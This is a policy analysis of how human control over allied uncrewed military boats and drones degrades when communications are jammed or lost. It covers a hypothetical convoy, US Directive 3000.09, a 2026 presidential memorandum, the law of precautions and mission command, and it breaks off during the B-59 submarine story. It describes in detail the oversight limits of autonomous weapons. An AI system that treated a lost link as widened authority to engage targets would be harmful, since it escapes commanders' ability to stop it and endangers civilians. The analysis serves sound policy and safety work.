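# Keeping human control of allied military AI systems when communications fail

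## What happens to human control when communications fail

Armed forces increasingly use uncrewed boats, aircraft and ground vehicles. These systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to steer, to recognise objects and sometimes to choose what to attack. The people responsible for them are usually on a ship or at a base, and direct them by radio or satellite. A link is the communications between a system and its human commander, or between one system and another. Human control means the ability of responsible people to set what a system may do, to know what it did, and to stop it or change what it does within a known time. Much of that ability depends on the link, so people lose some of it when the link fails. If the systems belong to several allied states, the failure may also cut the allies off from each other.

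In the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most of their future operations.

### How links fail

Jamming is the best-known cause of communications failure. A jammer transmits noise on the receiver's frequency and drowns out the signal, as the *Satellite Jamming Primer* explains for satellites. An enemy can also attack the network's software or destroy the satellites and relay stations that carry the traffic.

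Many links fail without enemy interference. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the link to an operator as a tether that terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut as surely as electronic warfare can. Curvature especially affects small boats because their antennas sit low. By a standard approximation, two antennas lose radio line of sight at a distance, in kilometres, of about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. A boat's antenna 3 metres above the water and a ship's antenna at 20 metres lose line of sight at about 25 kilometres, while two boats with antennas at 3 metres lose it at about 14.

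Equipment also breaks or runs out of capacity. In August 2025 a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats floating idle off California and halted a test for almost an hour. This account comes from NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*, a syndicated Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. Starlink had also struggled in other Navy tests that April because controlling several boats and flying drones at once took so much data, so a force can overload its own link by adding vehicles. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that he thinks a cheap service available everywhere is worth the risk of an outage. He may well be right that the service is worth buying, but somebody still has to decide what the boats do during an outage.

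Sometimes a force cuts the link itself, because radio transmissions give away a position and a unit may go silent to hide. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins, 2025), a paper by US Army and British defence researchers, separates planned breaks from unplanned ones. Before a planned break, commanders can work out how long it will last and delegate authority, which is permission to take a stated kind of action within stated limits. For example, an aircraft about to fly behind a mountain already carries its route and tasks. Jamming comes without notice, so any delegation has to be in place before anyone knows that the force will need it.

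The usual preparation is a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency), a list of communication methods that a unit works down as each one fails. Chan and colleagues add that waiting out a short break may take fewer resources than repairing it, and that commanders may be able to recover enough command without recovering the whole network. For example, a channel with too little bandwidth for video can still carry an order to stop.

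### Slow, one-way and absent links

"Degraded communications" means links that are slow, intermittent, one-way, corrupted or absent. These conditions cause different problems, so a design that handles one may handle another badly.

A slow link delivers every message, but late. A commander can stop an attack only if the boat's report, the commander's decision and the order back together take less time than the warning the boat gives before it fires. Suppose a boat sends its warning 40 seconds before firing, each message takes 20 seconds and the commander needs 15 seconds to decide. The order to stop arrives after 55 seconds, 15 seconds too late. The commander also sees outdated positions, since an attack craft at 40 knots covers about 400 metres while the report is in transit. The danger is easy to miss because the display still shows boats and the stop command still goes out, so the operator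 may go on trusting a veto that no longer works.

One-way links are common because jamming acts on the receiver. A jammer close to the boats can drown out incoming orders while the ship, farther away, still receives the boats' reports. The commander can then watch an engagement (a use of force against a particular target) but cannot intervene. In the opposite case, orders arrive but reports do not. The Aerospace Corporation's *Communications system jamming resulting in denial of service*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, describes how an attacker who jams only the returning signal leaves ground controllers unaware of what the vehicle is doing. The same happens when a boat keeps radio silence but continues to listen. Its commander can still order it to stop, but cannot see what it is doing and gets no confirmation.

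When a link is absent, nothing passes in either direction, and the first difficulty is noticing this. Soldiers often do not realise that their radios are impaired, according to Chan and colleagues. A machine that receives nothing cannot distinguish a commander who has nothing to add from one whose orders are not arriving, unless it has further evidence, such as the absence of an expected regular signal or a count of lost and delayed messages. On an intermittent link, a commander who sends an order and receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the order was lost or only the reply. Corrupted links are worse in one respect, since a forged or garbled order may look like a real one.

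### Three parts of human control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the popular phrase "meaningful human control" has never had an agreed meaning. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. For the problem of lost links, it helps more to ask when people exercise control than what to call it. Roff and Moyes (2016) took this approach in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats. Roff later summarised the approach for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law as three nested levels of control that apply before, during and after war. The same division works for a single mission. People set limits beforehand, intervene during the action, and learn and correct afterwards.

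Intervention depends on the communication link more than any other part of human control does. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists three things an operator needs to supervise a machine: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link. A slow link uses up the time. A one-way link removes awareness if the operator can only send and the mechanism if the operator can only receive, and losing the link entirely removes all three.

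| State of the link | Limits set beforehand | Intervening during the action | Learning and correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | In force; the commander can revise them, late | Only where the warning is longer than the round trip | Late, perhaps incomplete |
| Orders arrive, reports do not | In force; the commander can revise them, without confirmation | Possible, but blind | Waits for the reports |
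| Reports arrive, orders do not | In force, but frozen | None | The commander learns at once and cannot correct |
| Absent | In force, but frozen | None | Waits for the link, if the logs survive |

Limits set beforehand remain in place in every row. The ICRC (2022), in its position on autonomous weapon systems, calls for limits on types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, as well as effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. When the link fails, a boat can still carry the limits on board, but an operator can no longer supervise it. If a designer accepted loose limits because an operator would be watching, the safeguard that made them acceptable is then gone.

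But frozen limits become outdated, because they reflect what the commander knew and wanted when the link last worked. The boats can follow them perfectly even after the reasons for them have disappeared. Losing the link can also delay or prevent learning from mistakes. If the recognition software on one boat mistakes a fishing vessel for an attack craft, a commander with a working link may catch the error after the first shot. Without the link, the software can repeat the mistake until the boat runs out of ammunition or its permission to fire ends. If the boat sinks, the only record of the error may be lost.

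Losing the link removes little human control if the operator was only approving prompts while it worked. Roff and Moyes argue that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The ICRC warns that supervisors tend to trust automation too readily and may lack awareness of the situation. Testers should find out how much the operator was contributing before they measure the effect of jamming, or they may overstate the loss of control.

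Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" is the wrong aim because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micro-manage them. They would have people command the machines instead, much as officers in a mission command system state the purpose and the limits and leave the means to subordinates. The objection is fair if control means steering, but it is weaker if control includes limits set beforehand, because setting them is a large part of what a commander does. Replacing "control" with "command" also does not help with the hardest case, in which the commander changes the order and the machines do not receive the change.

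### Autonomous weapons, cut-off groups and diverging records

What a weapon can do without its communications link depends largely on who selects its targets. The most commonly cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, but a type of vessel does not, so a boat ordered to engage "uncrewed attack craft" is selecting its own targets if it finds and attacks such craft by itself.

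The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that international forums have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, though the ICRC (2026) uses wording close to the American definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into its weapons. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that directs a force as well as the weapons. For a group of boats, that would include the program that divides targets among them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the Pentagon to update the American text within 90 days.

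When communications fail, AI systems can lose contact with the commander and the rest of the force but still reach each other. Computer scientists call this split a network partition. The cut-off group can still share sensor data and divide up work, so it remains capable and may remain dangerous.

While groups are out of contact, their records diverge. Each system keeps tracks, which are running estimates of an object's position, movement and identity, and a log of orders received and actions taken. Suppose two groups share a permission for six engagements, and the first uses two while the second uses one. The first group's count shows four left and the second's shows five. The true figure is three, but no machine in either group has the information to calculate it. Bringing such records back into agreement is called reconciliation. Chan and colleagues stress that it depends on accurate timestamps,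 because position reports merged in the wrong order can show a unit moving in a way it never did.

### The convoy

In an invented case that combines these problems, twelve uncrewed boats escort a convoy under a commander on a ship. Eight boats belong to State A and four to its ally, State B. The commander has authorized the boats to carry out at most six engagements in total, only against uncrewed attack craft, only inside a marked area and only until minute 60.

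| Minute | Event | Authority as the commander sees it | Authority as the boats hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The escort begins | Valid | Valid |
| 10 | Jamming splits the boats into a group of seven (five from A, two from B) and a group of five (three from A, two from B) | Valid | Valid |
| 25 | The commander cancels the authority; neither group receives the order | Cancelled | Valid |
| 50 | The link returns | Cancelled | Valid until the cancellation arrives |
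| 60 | The original authority runs out | Cancelled | Expired |

Neither group can reach the ship or the other group for 40 minutes. The commander withdraws the boats' authority after the first 15 minutes, but the boats continue to hold it for the other 25. The commander may have withdrawn it because of a ceasefire or a fishing fleet in the marked area, and the ship cannot tell the boats about either. If the jamming had continued, the authority would have ended only when its time limit expired, 35 minutes after the commander withdrew it.

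A fallback is what a system does by default when its link fails. One simple fallback is for the boats to stop all use of force at minute 10. This would respect any cancellation the commander might send, but it would let the enemy disarm the escort with only a jammer. Another is for the boats to carry on as ordered. This would keep the convoy defended, but the commander's decision would have no effect for 25 minutes, and two groups keeping separate counts could together exceed the limit of six. Neither fallback suits every function, because avoiding a collision and firing on another vessel carry different risks.

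Even when the link returns at minute 50, human control is not assured. The boats' old authority has ten minutes left, jamming may resume at any moment, and the cancellation must share the channel with 40 minutes of stored reports from twelve boats. Some of those reports may describe engagements that took place after minute 25.

Before the convoy sails, the designer therefore has to decide what the boats may do between minute 10 and minute 50, when nobody can correct them. The designer also has to decide what must happen at minute 50, and in what order, before any boat may use force again.

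## What law and policy allow a weapon system to do without a link

The designer has to know which choices are lawful before choosing what the boats do between minute 10 and minute 50. The law of armed conflict binds states and the people who fight for them, while a defence ministry's policy binds only that ministry, which can change or waive it. Neither that law nor current American or British policy flatly bans a weapon from using force while its link is down. American policy came closest to a ban in a sentence the Pentagon adopted in 2012 and dropped in 2023.

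### The sentence on lost links

The original version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012, dealt with lost links in a sentence about semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. It required designers to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. An uncrewed boat could therefore finish an attack that a person had ordered before the link failed, but it could not choose a new target.

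The rule allowed exceptions. It appeared in a list of weapons that could go through ordinary procurement, and under the next paragraph anything outside the list needed approval from three senior officials. A programme could therefore still ask for permission to let its boats choose targets after losing the link.

The official January 2023 text has no such sentence. It mentions failed communications only in the glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the possible causes of a "failure". The Department of Defense now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons.

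That wording keeps much of the old rule. A boat designed to choose its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption covers it. This may be why the clause-by-clause commentary in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) does not mention the deletion. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments only on the changes he thinks most significant.

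The deletion still has a drawback. The old sentence gave engineers one specific event to design for, and testers could simply cut the link and see whether the weapon picked a new target. The new wording applies to the modes the weapon is intended to have. If a software fault makes a boat start searching for targets after it loses its link, only the general duties to test the system and minimise failures cover the fault, because nobody intended that mode.

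| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, link lost | Only targets that an operator has already selected | No specific rule; senior review or another exemption if the weapon has an autonomous mode |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, such as a particular flotilla |
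| Supervised autonomous weapons exempt from senior review | Defence of crewed sites and platforms, with the weapon on the spot | Also networked defence, and defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Substantial changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule on re-approval | New senior review |

The 2023 text is the stricter of the two on the limits of an engagement. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

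A boat with no link cannot obtain operator input, so it must stop once it can no longer stay within its limits. But losing the link does not itself trigger this duty, so a jammed boat that is still inside its area at minute 30 may carry on. The clause also leaves open which intentions count after they change. From minute 25 the convoy commander wants nobody to fire, but the boats can only compare their conduct with the intentions they received at minute 0.

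The new definition of a specific target group (a discrete group such as one flotilla, never a class or type) determines what a boat may still attack as a semi-autonomous weapon without a link. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the directive. However, the directive does not settle how to treat a group that changes while the link is down. If the commander selects a flotilla of four attack craft and a fifth joins it five minutes after the jamming starts, it is unclear whether the fifth belongs to the group. A commander can avoid this ambiguity by listing the four tracks in the order instead of naming "the flotilla".

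### Which weapons escape senior review

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The exemptions have mattered in practice, since a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

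Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, the 2023 text exempts autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, to equipment. It also exempts "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons that target equipment to defend crewed installations and platforms against attacks that are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers. An exemption added in 2023 covers operator-supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre points out that this exemption does not require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming.

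The 2012 exemptions assumed that people were beside the weapon. Scharre observes that those people could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Because they needed no radio, theirs was the only form of supervision that jamming could not remove. The 2023 text dropped the requirement for people to be there, which probably matters more for lost links than the deleted sentence does.

Both versions define an "operator-supervised" system as one designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon system fails. Both also count jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure. Together, the definitions suggest that a boat is operator-supervised only if an operator can still stop it, or prevent unacceptable damage, while an enemy is jamming it.

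The stricter reading fits the words better. A programme office could answer that "designed to" describes the equipment and that no radio works under every condition, so a boat with a working stop command remains operator-supervised even when the command cannot get through. Under the stricter reading, an uncrewed boat that starts no new engagements after its link fails would still qualify for the exemption, apart from any engagement already under way. One that keeps choosing targets for 40 minutes without a link seems to need senior review.

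The directive forbids local commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. It also requires a new review of an approved weapon if the expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved. For example, a boat approved on the assumption that its link would drop only briefly may need another review if the enemy can now jam it for most of an hour. In urgent cases, any one of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver.

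When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version of the directive, it described the core as unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. For uncrewed boats that defend other uncrewed boats, the change was larger than either description suggests.

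### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Accounts of the rewrite from that summer describe it as unfinished, so it remains unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what a new text provides for lost links. A reviewer should check the Pentagon's directives website for a successor before relying on the 2023 wording.

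The memorandum is ambiguous about a boat without a link. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to watch what a system does and what results, and to correct it where necessary. Nobody outside a cut-off group can do either until the link returns. A cut-off weapon therefore doesn't meet the requirement if controllability has to be continuous, but a boat with good logs and a short time limit might meet it if controllability can be judged over a whole mission.

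The same paragraph of the memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The reference to companies follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI developer that refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. For the convoy, the wording counts against the most cautious fallback, in which the boats cease fire when they lose the link, because an adversary could then stop them from firing with a jammer.

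The memorandum defines "chain of command" as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose. Software may coordinate a cut-off group of boats, but under this definition it cannot become the next commander when the human one is out of reach, because it is not an individual. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

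Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked the Pentagon how the new text would prevent friendly fire, and warned that American forces could lose access, basing or overflight rights after an incident. An adversary might therefore provoke an incident by manipulating hastily fielded systems. For example, an enemy who knows what the boats do when they lose their link can start jamming just as a ferry enters the area.

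A defence official gave a more reassuring account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Neither version of the directive contains that phrase. Both require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include judgement exercised before launch. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same misunderstanding about the 2012 text. Taken literally, the official's statement would bar a boat that has lost its link from choosing any target, which the directive does not do.

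### What the Senate proposed

Congress could put stricter terms into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require weapons to let human operators supervise them and to include a method for intervening or terminating. Weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for their controllers, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would write the directive's review process into statute, create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

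Record-keeping is the only one of these requirements that can be met as well without a link as with one. Operators cannot supervise or intervene once the link is lost, and an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to take manual control. Whether the draft would forbid engagements by a cut-off group depends, as with the "operator-supervised" exemption, on whether a weapon must only have a stop command or must have one that works at the time. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about lost links, as the Pentagon did in 2012.

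The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain, and NOTUS noted that the Senate bill does not explain what appropriate human judgement means. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still saw a good case for legislation that makes people central to decisions to use force.

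### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. Even after the attack begins, the attacker must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

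Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states, includes a slightly softer version of the duty, under which each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

The protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians and civilian objects on land. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in line with the law of naval warfare. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of that law by a group of experts, contains its own duty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that collateral damage would be excessive. A fishing fleet in the convoy's marked area therefore has protection similar to that of civilians on land, though from a different source.

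Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon that nobody can recall is compatible with this duty. Opponents of such weapons argue that the duty assumes somebody can both notice the change and act on it. At minute 25, the convoy commander may know that fishing boats have arrived but be unable to stop the attack, while the attacking boats could stop it but lack that information. On this view, a state that sends out such a weapon has made compliance impossible in advance.

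Defenders reply that armed forces have always used weapons they cannot recall. Nobody considers artillery unlawful because its shells cannot be called back. They argue that the law requires people to do what is feasible, so where recall is not feasible, they must meet that duty through planning.

The reply is sound for a shell, which lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire. It is much weaker for a boat that holds authority for an hour, because far more can change in that time. The comparison supports weapons that can't be recalled only if they act soon after a person's last judgement, or where little is likely to change.

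A second disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If the whole escort mission is a single attack, the commander makes the main judgement at minute 0 and the duty to suspend the attack lasts until minute 60. If each of the six possible engagements is a separate attack, somebody has to take precautions for each, and a cut-off group has nobody in it to do so. The ICRC holds that these duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that people cannot transfer them to a machine.

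Engineers can still help people comply with the law, for example by designing a boat to break off an attack when its confidence in the target's identity falls or its sensors detect people aboard the target. But the boat cannot detect everything that might matter to a commander, and current law expects people to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

### The negotiations in Geneva

The ICRC wants states to settle these questions in a new treaty. Besides the limits on use and the supervision described earlier, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and a ban on those that target people. The second ban would not apply to the convoy's boats as long as they attack only uncrewed craft. The first might apply if it proved too hard to predict how a cut-off group divides targets.

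Many governments agree that a treaty is needed, with Austria, Brazil and Mexico among the most active. Most of them support banning some weapons and regulating the rest. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also reports that some organisations have called for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on the subject. The vote showed broad concern but did not commit the 166 states to a treaty.

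The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, mainly arguing that existing law already governs them. American officials also say that careful use of autonomy could make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian harm. Several opponents of a treaty see little point in rules that their rivals might ignore. This objection is serious because an outsider cannot easily tell from a boat's hull what its software will do without a link.

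The UN expert group's work is the clearest guide to what common rules might contain. Its 2023 report called on states, when necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group's later draft text kept those limits as ways of exercising human judgement and control. They suit a boat that has lost its link because its own clock, counter and navigation can enforce them. The area limit is the least reliable, since an enemy who jams the command link may well jam satellite navigation too, and a boat that cannot determine its position cannot detect whether it has left the area.

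The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate was to report to the treaty's 2026 review conference and to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. In November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules, so a designer working now has no new international rule to apply. Limits on time, area and targets seem a reasonable guess at what a future rule would require.

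### British policy

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. It implements the principles of a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

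The 2022 statement accepts that this involvement can be either live supervision or operating limits that people set beforehand. A British boat could therefore satisfy the policy without a link, if the limits were tight enough for the place and the task. The British policy states more openly than the American one where control lies after a link fails. But it gives designers less to test, because "context-appropriate" has no fixed measure. For example, six engagements in an hour might be acceptable in empty water but indefensible outside a busy port.

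### The convoy under these rules

If State A applies the 2023 American directive to its eight boats, a boat that finds its own targets under the commander's order is an autonomous weapon from minute 0, before any jamming, because the order names only a type of craft. State B's rules may be narrower. In this example, the commander has selected a flotilla of four craft by minute 10, and a fifth craft appears at minute 15.

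| What a cut-off boat can do | Approval needed under the 2012 text | Approval needed under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Finish attacking the four selected craft | Ordinary procurement | Ordinary procurement, if the boat has no autonomous mode |
| Attack the fifth craft to protect a crewed merchant ship | Senior review | Ordinary procurement, if the boat is operator-supervised and the attack is urgent or overwhelming |
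| Attack the fifth craft to protect another uncrewed boat | Senior review | Ordinary procurement, if the boat is operator-supervised |
| Jam the fifth craft without damaging it | Ordinary procurement | Ordinary procurement |

If "operator-supervised" is read strictly, boats built to keep attacking new targets after minute 10 do not qualify for the exemptions in the middle two rows, so State A would need senior approval before fielding them. The prudent course is to seek that approval and tell the officials that the 40-minute separation is an expected condition of use.

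Approval would not settle whether a particular attack is lawful. If the commander cancelled at minute 25 because of a ceasefire, Article 57 has little relevance, since its duty to suspend an attack concerns the target's status and harm to civilians, but firing could still break the ceasefire. If the commander cancelled because of a fishing fleet, the law of precautions applies directly, and an investigator would look at what the commander could have foreseen at minute 0. If the fleet had crossed the marked area at about the same time every morning, an authority lasting until minute 60 was too long when the commander issued it, whether or not anyone jammed the link.

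## What mission command offers for machines and where it fails

Long before radio existed, commanders had to give authority to people they could not reach. Armies developed mission command for this purpose. A superior states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose the means. This approach is relevant to the convoy's boats because it assumes that nobody may be able to correct a subordinate in time. But armies designed it for trained officers, and parts of it transfer badly to software.

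### From Prussia to NATO

Prussian reformers began developing mission command after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806. They concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who led that staff from 1857, was appalled by how much paper a staff war game used in 1858 and wrote that an order should contain only what the subordinate "cannot determine on his own", according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*. The German army added the approach, known as *Auftragstaktik*, to its regulations in 1888.

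Harvard's *Airmen and Mission Command* attributes the decline of mission command in the Second World War more to radio than to Hitler, because radio let the highest headquarters intervene directly. AI could have a similar effect while communications work. In a paper summarised in T2COM's *Mission Command*, a US Army bibliography of officers' papers, Captain Stephanie Albanese warns that senior commanders may stop delegating once AI gives them the same live picture as their subordinates.

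The current American version dates from 2012, when General Martin Dempsey, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a white paper urging all the services to adopt mission command. *Mission Command and Cross-domain Synergy* (2013), a paper from the Pentagon's joint training staff (Joint Staff J7), quotes his description of mission command as a "continual cognitive effort" to understand, adapt and direct. The fullest statement of the doctrine is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019). It implements a NATO agreement on commanding allied land forces, and NATO's own joint doctrine also favours mission command. Officers from States A and B may therefore share a vocabulary even if their boats' software does not.

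Mission command gives subordinates freedom to act, but the U.S. Army expects commanders to tighten control when the risk is high, the law or ethics are unclear, or units must coordinate closely. Commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

### The seven principles applied to machines

Competence is first on the Army's list of principles. Commanders judge it from training and experience, and usually assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one. That assumption is unsafe for AI. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A machine can have a more detailed test record than any officer, but a commander cannot safely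 extrapolate from it. For example, a boat that reliably recognises attack craft in clear weather may not do so in fog.

The doctrine's second principle is mutual trust. Soldiers take the initiative more readily if they believe their commander will support them afterwards. That doesn't apply to a boat, so the principle covers only people's reliance on the boat. They can rely on it too much or too little, as Captain Nathanial Catt argues in another paper in the T2COM bibliography. Reliance also takes time to build. "You can't surge trust," a senior officer remarks in Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020). State B's officers can't develop justified confidence in State A's software in the hour before the convoy sails.

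Machines can contribute most to shared understanding where it consists of data. Boats in a cut-off group can exchange tracks faster than crews could describe them by voice, and software can filter information for human leaders, as *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* illustrates with a drone strike scene written like fiction. But the data doesn't include the reasons a fishing fleet matters politically. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could express intent to a swarm, provided the soldier and the algorithm share a set of reference points. They want the Army to build an inventory of these references from exercises and past decisions, but nobody can update it aboard the boats between minute 10 and minute 50.

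Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, and it sets the limits of a subordinate's initiative. Joint Staff J7 advises commanders to check how others interpret their intent before issuing it, because subordinates may read it very differently. This check is easier with machines than with people. A designer can run the boats' software through thousands of simulated encounters overnight and look for cases where it does something the commander did not intend, although the simulations will miss situations that nobody thought to include.

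*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes embedding intent and operational constraints inside AI systems so that control does not depend on occasional human intervention. This would help while the link is down, but embedded intent can become outdated, like the boats' other frozen limits.

Mission orders state the result wanted and leave the method to the subordinate. Moltke's rule was that an order should contain everything the subordinate cannot work out alone, and nothing else. Under this rule, an order to a human officer need not forbid firing on a lifeboat, because the officer can work that out. An uncrewed boat may not be able to, so its order needs many more prohibitions, even if it leaves the route and formation open.

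Disciplined initiative is the part of mission command that transfers worst to machines. The U.S. Army requires subordinates to depart from their orders when the situation has changed and they cannot reach their commander, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. If they are unsure whether to ask or to act, they should act. This makes sense for a lieutenant who can see that the bridge in the plan has collapsed, but if a weapon choosing targets followed the same rule, jamming its link would widen its authority. For the boats, losing the link should never permit an engagement that the order did not already permit. They can still have wide freedom in how they steer, search and share work.

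Initiative also includes the freedom to refuse. In a paper that T2COM summarises, Dash Dalrymple worries that delegating decisions to AI removes subordinates who can reject an unethical order. Designers can program a boat to refuse specified actions, but it will recognise a wrong they didn't specify only if its general judgement is good enough.

A machine can calculate a risk, but someone who must answer for the result has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the commander lets a boat fire at a target identified with 95 per cent confidence. If that figure is accurate and errors are independent, six engagements at exactly this level carry about a 26 per cent chance of at least one wrong target. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent cuts the chance to about 6 per cent, but the boats may then hold fire against real attackers. The commander has to choose the threshold before sailing, and Joint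 Staff J7 recommends stating explicitly who may take which risks.

The Army also tells subordinates to practise mission command before communications break down. This advice suits machines too, because operators can run the boats under their cut-off rules while the link still works and intervene if the result is wrong.

### The submarine B-59

Mission command has exceptions even for people. Joint Staff J7 names nuclear weapons as a case that needs more detailed control, and an incident during the Cuban missile crisis shows why.

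On October 27, 1962, American destroyers in the Atlantic found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges as signals to make it surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but B-59's officers apparently never received it. The submarine's crew were out of contact with Moscow, and their boat was dangerously hot and short of battery power.

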